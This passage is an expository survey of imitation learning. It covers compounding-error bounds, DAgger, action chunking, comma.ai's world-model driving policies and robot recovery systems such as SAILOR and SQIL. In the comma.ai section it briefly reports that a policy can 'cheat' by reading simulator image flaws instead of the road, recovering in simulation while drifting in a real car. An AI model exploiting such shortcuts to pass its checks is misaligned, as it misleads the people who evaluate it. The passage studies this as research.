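Only the last cell is quadratic. It covers the tasks Rajaraman and colleagues used for their lower bound, in which the expert's action in a given state can differ from step to step. A driving network normally uses the same weights at every step, so it belongs in the middle column. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, its bound is about 8.5 points for a run of 100 steps and 17 for a run of 200.

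The proof that the clone avoids quadratic growth does not rely on the clone recovering from its mistakes. It counts a run as bad if the clone and the expert would disagree anywhere in it, and assumes each bad run loses the full range R. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert are in the same states, so the share of bad runs is the same whichever of them is acting. The demonstrations can therefore be used to estimate what share of the clone's own runs will be bad.

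The older argument starts from the average error per step, which doesn't show how errors are distributed across runs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, one clone might err at every step of a single run in 1,000, while another might err once in each of 100 runs out of 1,000. Only the second clone can ruin 10% of its runs, and the quadratic bound has to allow for it. Foster and colleagues bound the share of bad runs directly, and their bound doesn't rise with T when all steps share one policy.

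DAgger can't improve on this in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a recoverability of 1, in which every learner loses at least on the order of T/N, even if it can query the expert. But if the expert acts partly at random, as people do, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can grow with T², even with queries to the expert. And if no candidate policy matches the expert, an extra factor of T can return.

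Foster and colleagues also cloned two expert networks, one that controlled Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure, and one that played the Atari game BeamRider. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer runs didn't count for more. On Walker2d, the clone's loss hardly changed with the horizon. On BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

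The loss did grow with the horizon in two other tasks. It grew clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and slightly when a car had to dodge obstacles on a grid. A measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the car. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth in loss to the expert becoming harder to represent. All four clones were trained without a reward, so its absence can't explain why the loss grew in some tasks and not others.

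### When the network can't match the expert

Real networks rarely match their experts exactly. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) divide imitation learning problems by how well the demonstrations cover the clone's states in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. In their Easy regime, the network can represent the expert, and enough data drives the error to zero, so there is no error to compound. In the Hard regime, the network can't represent the expert, and the clone also reaches states that the expert never visits. The error can then grow as T²ε, and only querying the expert further can prevent this.

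A "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The network can't match the expert, but the expert visits every state the clone reaches, at least 1/C as often as the clone does. Plain cloning then loses at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 5 and u = 2, the first bound is 1 and the second is 10. An engineer with a simulator can do better still without going back to the expert, by finding which states the clone reaches and giving the recorded examples of those states more weight in training. Spencer and colleagues call their family of such methods ALICE, and prove that its losses are of order Tε under suitable assumptions.

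Their example of a feedback loop is a car approaching a yellow light. Drivers hold the brake for many steps in a row, so a network that receives its previous action as an input can predict most of the recorded actions by repeating it. Suppose the driver changes pedal once every 50 steps. Repeating the last action is then right 98% of the time on the recordings. When the clone drives, the previous action it receives is its own, so after braking once by mistake, it keeps braking.

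A clone like this may well have no goal, but one misleading input causes both its high score on the recordings and its failure on the road. DAgger would expose the problem, because the expert would choose the throttle in all the states where the clone brakes needlessly. Spencer and colleagues also found that several commonly used benchmarks belong to the Easy regime, where plain cloning gave excellent results once the network was large enough. A researcher who used a smaller network on the same benchmark could easily have reported compounding errors.

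### When corrections do the damage

Like Ross and Bagnell's theorem, Foster and colleagues' guarantee is based on counting each action as right or wrong, so it gives no useful limit for continuous actions such as steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can reduce its average error to order 1/N from N examples and still never hit the exact value. The effect of the small errors that remain depends on how the system responds to them.

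A one-dimensional version of their paired systems shows how badly this can go. Let x be how far the system is from where it should be, and suppose that it moves as

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + aₜ

where a is the action, ρ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The learner doesn't know which. Take ρ = 1.1. If ξ = +1, the action −1.1x brings the system back to zero in one step. If ξ = −1, the same action sends it to −2.2x, more than twice as far away on the other side. An expert that keeps x at zero never reveals the sign.

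Near zero, any smooth rule that depends only on the current x behaves like a = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the distance from zero by the size of 1.1 + k or of −1.1 + k, depending on the sign of ξ, and for any k, at least one of these is 1.1 or more. At a factor of 1.1 per step, an error of a millimetre grows to about 14 metres in 100 steps.

Even if the learner in this example is told that x should be zero, it still lacks the sign of ξ. The full theorem holds for one fixed cost function shared by all the systems, so giving the learner the cost in advance doesn't help. For systems that settle when left alone, the learner's error can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor of order 1.05^T, roughly 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200, until it reaches a ceiling. For systems that don't settle by themselves, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that learns from the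 demonstrations alone can avoid it.

The theorem for systems that settle covers only smooth policies that act on the current state alone and have simple noise. In the example, a policy with memory could try an action, see which way x moved and work out the sign. *Action chunking*, committing to several actions before observing the state again, gives up frequent feedback instead. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove that with long enough chunks, the error during control is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The proof requires that the system settle by itself and that each planned chunk would settle it under some model of the dynamics, even an incorrect one. Disturbances then die out between observations faster than bad corrections can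 amplify them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to hang up a tool, using clones trained on 100 demonstrations. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions before taking a new observation raised the success rate sharply. The number of actions the network predicted mattered much less than the number it carried out. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body that doesn't stabilize by itself.

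This is a problem for the argument from failed recovery. A chunking clone has fewer chances to detect and correct its errors, yet it did better on the tool task. If clones failed because nothing in them tried to get back on course, giving them fewer chances to do so shouldn't help. In the theory, at least, the frequent attempts at correction cause the failure.

For systems that don't settle, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert demonstrates. The machine carries out a slightly altered version of each action the expert chooses, but the recording keeps the original. The noise pushes the system a little off the path, so the recording shows how the expert responds. Some runs stay free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path and a clone trained only on them would learn the wrong average. With half the runs noisy and the rest clean, the clone's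 error provably grows at most in proportion to the horizon. This guarantee requires smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert that can recover from small disturbances.

Adding noise to the expert's actions works because a clone's mistakes also enter the system through its actions. The noise pushes the system most strongly in the directions in which the clone's own errors would grow fastest. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the actions the expert originally chose improved performance to about the level of methods that query the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was reliable, while DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because poor early clones produced poor runs for the expert to label.

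The expert in this procedure never sees the clone make a mistake. The proof requires the clone to match both the expert's actions on the path and how those actions change when the state shifts slightly. A set of local reactions can meet that condition, and so could a system that works out how to reach a goal, so the resulting recovery doesn't show which the clone has learned.

### Two tests from 2026

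In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to language models that fix software bugs over many turns of searching, editing and running code. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Even when the student acted, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, and the student trained on the teacher's action. The training set had 2,338 tasks. The table gives the percentage of 466 tasks solved on a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

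| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger solved about 20 more tasks than cloning with the smaller student and 30 more with the larger. To check whether DAgger had also reduced the mismatch it was meant to fix, Li and colleagues let the 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and measured how far its word probabilities were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With cloning, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as the student kept training on the teacher's runs. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

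On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own states, with the teacher scoring each word, but the student acts alone throughout. For the 4B model, it was barely better than cloning. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students soon getting into hopeless situations, so that the teacher mostly labels those. In DAgger, the teacher's turns bring the run back to useful states. Training on the student's states therefore isn't enough if the student can learn little from most of them.

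Even after DAgger, the 4B student failed on almost three quarters of the tasks. It submitted a fix for 97.9% of them, so most failures were submitted fixes that didn't work, and a language model used as a judge classed 64% of those as wrong solutions. Some may have started with an early mistake. Others probably reflect a small model's limited ability to fix bugs, which learning to recover from mistakes wouldn't solve.

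Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used a form of DAgger to test why robot clones often do best when they carry out several actions before looking again. A common explanation is that this limits compounding errors. If so, reducing those errors by other means should give the most help to clones that look after every action, and the advantage of carrying out several actions at a time should shrink. They tested this on a simulated robot that picks up a table leg and screws it into the table top. The clones saw the two most recent images and carried out between 1 and 15 actions at a time.

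They used two scripted experts. One chose its actions using only information the clone could also see. The other had hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements, as people do. Starting with clones trained on 200 demonstrations, the researchers ran three rounds of correction. In each round, they took failed runs, picked the moment when an expert should have stepped in, and recorded 40 corrections from there. The best chunk length became slightly shorter for clones of the first expert and didn't noticeably change for clones of the second.

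With only 100 demonstrations of the simpler expert, the clone did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding errors mattered. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, chunking had only a small effect. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues may have seen a larger benefit from chunking on the tool task because they used so little data, or because their expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs of such an expert can make the demonstrated actions depend on more than the current state. The comparison between the two causes covers only the table-leg task, so compounding errors may matter more on other tasks.

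The failures that remained after the corrections are most likely to be mistaken for a missing goal. The robot repeatedly lined itself up with the table leg without grasping it, or hovered over the hole without inserting the leg. The expert with hidden plans had also paused and realigned before going on, and two images don't show how long a pause has lasted or how many attempts came before. Each repetition was therefore a reasonable prediction of what the expert would do next, and the new corrections contained the same ambiguity.

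The clones had seemed unable to get on with the task because they lacked a record of what they had already done, and giving them more memory largely solved the problem. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, clones that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs. The best clone with two images had to carry out six actions at a time to reach 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, going from two images to eight raised the success rate and lowered the best number of actions at a time from eight to two, though each setting had only 20 trials.

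## Driving clones that cannot return to the lane

Long before DAgger, engineers knew that recordings of good driving don't teach a clone how to get back into its lane, so they made the missing examples themselves. Pomerleau's ALVINN learned from a person driving a converted van down the middle of the road. For each camera image, software produced 14 more, shifted and rotated as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned up to six degrees from its actual heading. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau paired each altered image with the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the person had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead. The network had only five units between its inputs and outputs, yet it learned to follow a road in about five minutes and then drove at up to 20 miles an hour.

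Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, did much the same at the chip maker NVIDIA, with about 72 hours of driving data and a larger network. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the central one, recorded real off-centre views, and software generated views from other positions and angles. The label for each of these views was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues say that without such views the car would slowly drift off the road, but they don't report testing a network trained without them.

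In both systems, the engineers chose where the car should return to and used geometry and a simple model of the car to work out the steering, so the network only had to reproduce the answers. Other teams have recorded people recovering from bad positions, or had a planner with inside information about a simulator compute the way back. These methods, which *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as fragile and expensive, also supply the destination from outside the clone.

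A network can learn such corrections without learning their purpose. Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. The network drove well in that direction, but when the van returned with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. All its training labels had led back to the driver's path, but the network had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch.

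### Better predictions, worse driving

Comma.ai makes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people add to ordinary cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, its engineers Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) compared a plain clone with two policies that had practised recovering. All three used the same frozen feature extractor, which condenses camera images into a shorter list of numbers. The researchers trained only a small temporal model for each policy, which combines the numbers from successive images and outputs how the car should move.

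The plain clone is this small model trained off-policy to predict the human's path from recordings. The other two were trained on-policy in simulators. As in DAgger, the policy's own output moves the car, but software replaces the expert. The simulator generates the view from the new position, and the policy learns a plan for returning from there to the human's path.

The two on-policy versions differ in how the simulator makes its images. A *reprojective* simulator starts from a real video frame and an estimate of each point's distance from the camera. It then calculates how those points would look from a slightly different position and fills in whatever the original camera couldn't see. According to the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, this works for shifts of up to about four metres. Other cars in the scene don't react to the simulated car, and reflections look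 wrong at night.

The reprojected images also have flaws that vary with the car's distance from the human's path. A policy can infer that distance from the flaws instead of the road, which comma.ai calls cheating. A policy that cheats recovers well in the simulator but drifts in a real car, where the images lack these flaws. Its recovery in the simulator would be poor evidence that it aims to stay in the lane.

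The other simulator is a world model, a network that predicts the next image from earlier images and the car's motion. It works on compressed images, which a decoder turns back into pictures. It can simulate a wider range of situations, and comma.ai expects the model's images to improve with more data and computation.

Goff and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which each output changes what the policy receives next, in MetaDrive, a third simulator. In 24 tests the car had to centre itself in its lane, and in 20 it had to change lanes. The plain clone passed 5 of the lane-centring tests and 8 of the lane changes. Both on-policy versions passed all 24 lane-centring tests and 19 or 20 of the lane changes. Yet the plain clone had the lowest error in predicting recorded human driving, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for the on-policy versions.

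comma.ai's engineers explain the clone's drift with a thought experiment. On a long, straight road, a driver who happens to be ten centimetres from the centre of the lane will most likely carry straight on. A clone in the same position therefore predicts that the car will go straight, and it is usually right. But if the wind or a lag in the steering moves the car a little further out, the clone again predicts that it will go straight. It can make one reasonable prediction after another and still leave the lane. The on-policy versions may have scored worse on the recordings because they would have corrected small offsets that the human drivers ignored.

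The recordings contain plenty of cars ten centimetres off centre, so the lack-of-data explanation doesn't quite fit here. More of these examples would only strengthen the clone's prediction that the driver will carry straight on. The explanation that a clone predicts a demonstrator who makes mistakes fits better, although a ten-centimetre offset is hardly a mistake for a person who will correct it when it grows. Larger offsets are rarer in the recordings, and a driver half a metre off centre may be moving into the next lane.

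*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in clones trained on a skilled driving program. They learn to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stop too often and have trouble starting again, much like the clone that kept braking at a yellow light. The expert clearly had the goal of getting somewhere, but it was waiting in most of the recorded moments when it was stopped.

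All three of comma.ai's policies used the same frozen extractor, and the other two passed every lane-centring test that the plain clone failed. The features must therefore have contained enough information about the road to bring the car back, and the simulated car was not too hard to control. The plain clone's small temporal model either had no destination to steer for or had never learned which movements lead back.

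### A planner that receives the end of the drive

On-policy training needs a correct answer for every state the policy reaches, and no human was in those states to give one. Earlier versions of openpilot used a hand-tuned planner to find a drivable path from the car's current state to the human's path, according to comma.ai's release notes *openpilot 0.10* (2025). The planner was a more elaborate form of Pomerleau's steering formula. Goff and colleagues replaced it with the plan head, an extra output of the world model that they trained to predict the path human drivers took.

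A plan head that receives only the past is itself a clone, so a policy trained on its answers would learn to drift. The remedy, *future anchoring*, works as follows:

1. The engineers take a recorded drive and divide it into some seconds of past, a gap, and a later stretch.
2. They train the world model to fill the gap with images and a path, given both the past and the later stretch.
3. In simulation, the policy's errors or added noise move the car off the recorded path. The later stretch stays as the human drove it.
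4. The world model generates the next image and a plan that leads from the car's current position to the recorded later state.
5. The policy, which never receives the later stretch, learns to produce that plan.

comma.ai's 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, give the dimensions of a recent version. The world model receives two seconds of past and one second of future video, with a gap of up to seven seconds in between. It has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving, or about 42,000 hours.

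Goff and colleagues report that without the anchor, the world model doesn't steer back from bad states. The companion post illustrates this by moving a simulated car half a metre to the left and letting the world model continue with and without a later state. With the later state, the car converges on its recorded position. These demonstrations don't include counts, so they don't show how often the car returns in either case.

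Bayes' theorem shows why one extra input could make such a difference. Let s be the car's current situation, a an action, and g the later state. Then

p(a | s, g) = p(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

An ordinary clone estimates p(a | s), how often drivers in situation s take action a. Conditioning the clone on the later state g as well weights this by p(g | s, a), the chance that a drive ends up at g after the driver takes action a in situation s.

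Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 drivers who are half a metre left of centre, 90 go straight and 10 steer right. Five seconds later, 5% of those who went straight and 80% of those who steered right are in the centre. The clone's most likely prediction is to go straight. But among drivers who end up in the centre, those who steered right outnumber those who went straight by 8 to 4.5, so a model that is given this later state predicts steering right with a probability of 64%.

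Both predictions come from the same recordings, which contain enough information to plan a return to the lane. But the clone's output also reflects all the drivers who were going somewhere else or were in no hurry to correct. A network doesn't have to calculate the two factors separately, but if it predicts well, its outputs have to agree with the formula.

### A missing destination or an easier prediction

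The anchor's effect could mean that the model could already steer back to the lane and lacked only a destination. The anchor doesn't contain the steering that leads to the later state, so the model has to work out a path itself, and when the simulated car has strayed, that path isn't in the recording. The destination also controls where the car goes. In the companion post's examples, the car changes lanes when the anchor is in another lane.

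If this is right, the argument from failed recovery is partly correct. Without the anchor, the model has no definite outcome to select actions for, and having one is part of having a goal under the working definition. But the model lacks less than the argument suggests, because the same network can plan a return as soon as it receives an outcome.

A more sceptical interpretation is that the anchor makes the prediction so easy that little planning remains. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, measured how much knowing the future helps in predicting actions. They wanted to train a clone on online videos of people playing Minecraft, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed. So they trained an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. With 1,962 hours of labelled play, it identified 90.6% of key presses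 correctly. A clone predicting actions from the past alone needed about a hundred times as much data to do equally well.

Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model has to learn. The clone must infer what the player intends, whereas the inverse dynamics model mostly has to learn how the game responds to the keys, which is much simpler. Similarly, comma.ai describes its anchored world model as an inverse dynamics model. On this view, the model returns to the lane because it has learned to join two given positions with a plausible curve, which it could do without much understanding of driving.

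In Minecraft, the next frame usually shows what a key press did, but a driving anchor can be seven seconds away and many paths lead to it, so the model can't read the steering directly from it. Still, in an empty lane, a smooth curve from the car to the anchor is nearly always a good plan. The two interpretations would give different predictions if the direct route were bad, for instance if it left the road.

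Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, examined such cases in clones that also receive a destination. These clones drove in the CARLA simulator and received *target points*, positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart along the route. For comparison, they trained a version of the clone that received only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". They trained each version three times, evaluated each training run three times, and averaged the results.

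| Information about the route | Share of route completed | Serious departures from the route per km |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 56% | 0.86 |
| Commands only, trained with shifted and rotated views | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target points | 84% | 0 |

Giving the clones target points to drive toward helped much more than adding artificial off-centre views. When Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes, the clones with target points planned paths toward the nearest one. This usually took them back to the lane centre, where their training data applied again. The demonstrations always passed through the target points, so heading for the nearest one was an easy rule to learn.

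But the rule didn't take the road into account, so when the next point lay beyond a bend, some clones headed straight for it, cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. One of them produced a map of the surrounding road as a side task, and the map was quite accurate even where the planned path left the road. The network had the information it needed to follow the bend, but the part that planned the path didn't use it.

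Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the features had lost most of their spatial layout by the time they reached this part. When they changed the design to preserve the layout, the clones completed 93% of the route, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated views then reduced the collisions to 0.10. So a destination can supply what a clone was missing, even when the clone uses it crudely, and a clone that returns to its lane may only be heading for a point.

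comma.ai's anchored model has a different peculiarity. In some of the generated videos, the car's later position lies beyond a traffic light, and the light turns green. A planner chooses only what the car does and has to take the light as it comes. The anchored model generates a whole scene that leads to the later state, including events the car can't control. The formula permits this, because drivers who are past a light five seconds later have usually had a green one.

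The difference hardly matters for steering back into a lane, since the car's sideways position depends mainly on its own steering. It matters more for the general question of whether the model plans, because a system that selects actions for their outcomes has to separate what its actions cause from what merely tends to accompany the outcome. Nothing in the anchored model's training forces it to do so.

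In the most plausible account, which combines the two interpretations, the model lacked a destination, but once it had one, it could easily return to the lane using what it had learned about human driving. Its failure without the anchor is therefore weak evidence that it lacked knowledge of the road or the car, but better evidence that it lacked the lane centre as a destination.

### Driving without the anchor

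The policy can't use the anchor in a real car, because the later state hasn't happened yet. In openpilot 0.11, a small network receives two seconds of recent context and has learned to reproduce the actions that the anchored world model produced. It can't observe which later state each action was based on, so its best prediction is a correction that suits most of those states. Most drivers end up near the middle of a lane, so the correction usually steers the car back there.

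It is harder to say whether the on-policy versions acquired a goal or a set of corrections. Unlike a robot that plans with a learned reward, they don't need to compare possible actions by their results. comma.ai trained openpilot 0.11's feature extractor to predict lane lines and road edges, among other things, so its features probably give the car's position in the lane fairly directly. A rule that steers in proportion to the car's offset from the lane centre, much like the kart controller in the DAgger experiments, might pass all the lane-centring tests. A network that located the lane centre and chose a path because it led there could pass them too.

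Either answer is a problem for the argument from failed recovery. If the on-policy versions have only corrections, they recover without a goal, as the kart did. If they have a goal, the argument may be right that the plain clone lacks one. But then the goal came from supervised training on plans derived from human drives, with no reward for staying in the lane, so imitation as such can't explain why the plain clone lacks it.

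How far a policy's corrections extend beyond its training examples gives some indication of whether it has the expert's goal. The reprojective simulator could produce only small deviations in speed, and according to *openpilot 0.11*, policies trained in it did not reliably reach a reasonable speed on the highway. The learned simulator allowed larger deviations. comma.ai started the new policy at different speeds on an empty highway, including from a standstill, and found it much better at settling on an appropriate speed.

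If a policy had learned from small deviations to aim for a certain speed, we might expect it to accelerate from a standstill too. The older policies often didn't, which is consistent with their having learned a set of corrections that extends about as far as the training examples. But a policy with the right aim may also have failed to accelerate because a standstill was too different from its training examples, and comma.ai changed the source of the images along with the range of speeds.

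A more informative test would put the car where the usual correction makes things worse. For example, an obstacle might block the direct way back to the lane centre, so that the car has to steer away from the centre first. A policy that steers in proportion to its offset would hit the obstacle, while one that selects paths by where they lead could go around it, if it had learned enough about obstacles. Both policies might pass all 24 lane-centring tests.

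## Robot policies that recover by search or by retrieval

SAILOR, a control system for robot arms, tries out corrections to a clone's plan in a learned simulator and picks those with the best predicted results. Another system, DARP, finds moments in the demonstrations that resemble the current one and adapts what the expert did then, without predicting results. Both can recover where an ordinary clone fails, but they suggest different explanations of what the clone was missing.

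### How SAILOR chooses an action

Jain, Mohta and colleagues argue in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) that cloning teaches an agent only what the expert did in the states the expert visited, so the agent often can't recover from a mistake that takes it to other states. They say that to recover, a robot has to predict what its actions will do and judge which outcomes are better. A clone that can't judge outcomes lacks something close to a goal, but a clone may also fail to recover because it doesn't know what its actions will do.

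SAILOR has four learned parts. The base policy is a diffusion policy, a type of clone that refines random numbers into a plan, which in SAILOR is eight actions long. The world model, like comma.ai's, works on compressed images, called latent states, and predicts how each action changes them. The reward model scores latent states. It is trained to score the expert's states higher, on average, than the states SAILOR itself reaches, so a high score means that a state looks like one of the expert's. The critic estimates the total score of the states that follow the end of the plan.

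Suppose a gripper is about to close a centimetre to the left of a can. SAILOR then does the following:

1. The base policy proposes eight actions, which would close the gripper on nothing.
2. The planner draws 256 random corrections, each a change to all eight actions, and adds each one to the base plan.
3. The world model predicts the states that each corrected plan would lead to.
4. The reward model scores these states, and the critic adds its estimate for everything afterwards.
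5. The planner shifts its random draws toward the corrections that scored best and draws another 256. It makes six such rounds in all.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, takes new images and starts again.

The total score of a plan is

R(z₀) + γR(z₁) + … + γ⁷R(z₇) + γ⁸V(z₈)

where z₀ to z₈ are the predicted latent states, R is the reward model, V is the critic, and γ = 0.997 makes later states count slightly less. SAILOR compares 1,536 corrected plans before each movement. It selects actions for their predicted outcomes, so it meets the working definition of having a goal, at least where its world model predicts well.

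Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and fitting a square tool into a slot, with between one and 100 demonstrations depending on the task. SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion-policy clone with the same demonstrations on every task and at every number of demonstrations. On three tasks they then gave the clone up to 200 demonstrations, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. The clone stopped improving at about 100 and still succeeded less often than SAILOR at 200.

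They also ran the base policy until it failed, reset the simulation to a point where the task could still succeed, and let SAILOR take over. In one of these failures, the base policy grasped a tool but narrowly missed the hook. In the runs they show, SAILOR finished the task, and the reward model distinguished its successful ending from the base policy's failure.

### What SAILOR learns from practice

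The plateau shows that more demonstrations of the same kind weren't enough, much as extra laps didn't help the kart. But SAILOR also practised in the simulator, for 100,000 to 500,000 steps depending on the task, so the plateau doesn't show that the clone had all the data it needed. SAILOR took 500,000 steps on the task of putting cereal in a bin, where a run lasts at most 150 steps. If the demonstrations kept to that limit, 200 of them contain at most 30,000 steps, none in states that SAILOR's own mistakes had produced.

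Jain and colleagues trained another system with the same kind of reward model but no world model, using reinforcement learning to adjust the diffusion policy's weights directly. Even with five times as much practice, it didn't match SAILOR. It might have caught up with more practice, so the comparison mainly shows that a world model lets a system learn more from the same amount of practice.

In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each recorded action in the state where the expert took it, and 0 for everything the agent did in practice. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that can follow it, so actions that lead back to demonstrated states become valuable. In a racing game, they started the car at right angles to the road, which the demonstrations never included. The clone tended to drive straight into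 the grass and averaged −45 points. The SQIL agent turned back onto the road and averaged 375, against the expert's 480. When the car started facing along the road, the clone and the SQIL agent both scored about 700.

They then removed parts of SQIL in a game where the player lands a spacecraft, again starting from a position missing from the demonstrations.

| Learner | Successful landings |
|---|---|
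| Plain clone | 7% |
| SQIL without practice | 12% |
| SQIL with practice, ignoring what follows each action | 41% |
| SQIL with practice runs by a random policy | 47% |
| SQIL | 89% |
| Expert | 93% |

Without practice, the same reward achieved almost nothing, so giving the agent a reason to return to the demonstrated states wasn't enough. Practice also helped much more when the agent generated it itself, in the states it would later meet. The 41% result is harder to interpret. Reddy and colleagues set the weight on future reward to zero so that the agent would ignore what follows an action. This removes information about where actions lead, but it also removes any reason to pursue later reward. The agent would fail in the same way whether it didn't know the way back or didn't value getting there.

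Knowledge of the dynamics seems to matter separately. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, kept the demonstrations and the amount of practice the same but changed where some of the practice took place. A second policy sought out states where the world model's predictions were uncertain but from which the main policy could probably still return to expert-like behavior. The main policy then imitated the expert better and coped better with disturbances. This agrees with the theoretical result that knowing the transitions lowers the worst-case loss.

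### Familiar states and the expert's outcome

A robot can return to states the expert visited without pursuing the expert's goal. The system in Sun and Song's *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) does this with a diffusion-policy clone, which plans the robot's actions, and a model that predicts their results. It has no reward model. The system changes the planned actions only when the robot's view differs too much from every view in the demonstrations, and it changes them so that the predicted view moves closer to the most similar expert view.

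Sun and Song trained the prediction model on successful and failed runs by partly trained versions of the clone. For comparison, they added the successful runs to the demonstrations and trained a new clone on the combined data. The table gives success rates with a fifth of the usual demonstrations, except for Libero-10, which used all of them.

| Task | Clone | Clone with its own successful runs added | Clone steered toward expert views |
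|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square tool | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Passing a hammer between arms | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Hanging a tool | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 (ten tasks) | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The extra runs helped when the clone copied them, but in four of the five rows they helped more when the system used them to learn what actions do. Copying also required someone to sort successful runs from failures, because a clone trained on all the runs did worse than one trained on the demonstrations alone.

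In a real-robot test, the arm started with its camera pointing away from the cup and saucer it had to handle. The clone kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. The steered version tilted the camera down until the objects came into view, then finished the task. The steering was meant only to reach a familiar view, and the clone could do the rest from there. Sun and Song note that their method corrects only short, local deviations.

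SAILOR's reward is closer to the expert's outcome than Sun and Song's steering is. A robot that waited at the start of a task would always be in a familiar state, so their steering would not correct it. SAILOR's training would lower the score of that state, because the robot would be there far more often than the expert was. To score well under SAILOR, the robot has to visit the expert's states about as often as the expert does, including those at the end of the task.

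In theory, too, resembling the expert can be enough. Suppose the expert's true reward belongs to some large family of scoring functions, and no function in that family gives the expert's states a higher average score than the learner's. Then the learner does as well as the expert by the true reward, without having to find out which function it is. But this guarantee covers average performance once the learner has matched the expert, so it doesn't help when matching is impossible, for instance because something blocks the expert's usual route.

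A learned score can also track the wrong features. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that networks trained to distinguish expert from learner images tend to pick up details irrelevant to the task, and then give poor guidance. Jain and colleagues checked for one symptom of a bad reward, in which a more thorough search finds plans that score well but fail. Success didn't fall when they drew eight times as many corrections per round. That is reassuring for those tasks, but it doesn't test situations in which pursuing the expert's outcome and repeating the expert's habits would lead to different actions. Suppose someone balances the can on the rim of the bin, where a nudge would tip it in. A system whose goal was to get the can into the bin would nudge it, but SAILOR might lift it first, as the expert always did.

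### Whether demonstrations reveal the goal

Researchers have long tried to overcome such habits with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy to maximize it. The inferred reward would apply in states the expert never visited, so a policy trained on it might recover where a clone can't. However, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that inferring the reward is difficult because many rewards lead to the same behavior.

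*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this precise for experts who choose better actions more often but not always. If r is a reward that explains the expert's behavior, so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for any bounded function Φ of the state. Here s′ is the next state and β is the weight on the future. The added terms pay the agent for entering states with a high Φ and charge it for leaving them, so they cancel over time and the best policy stays the same. The lecture note also states the converse, that the expert's behavior identifies the reward up to a function of this kind.

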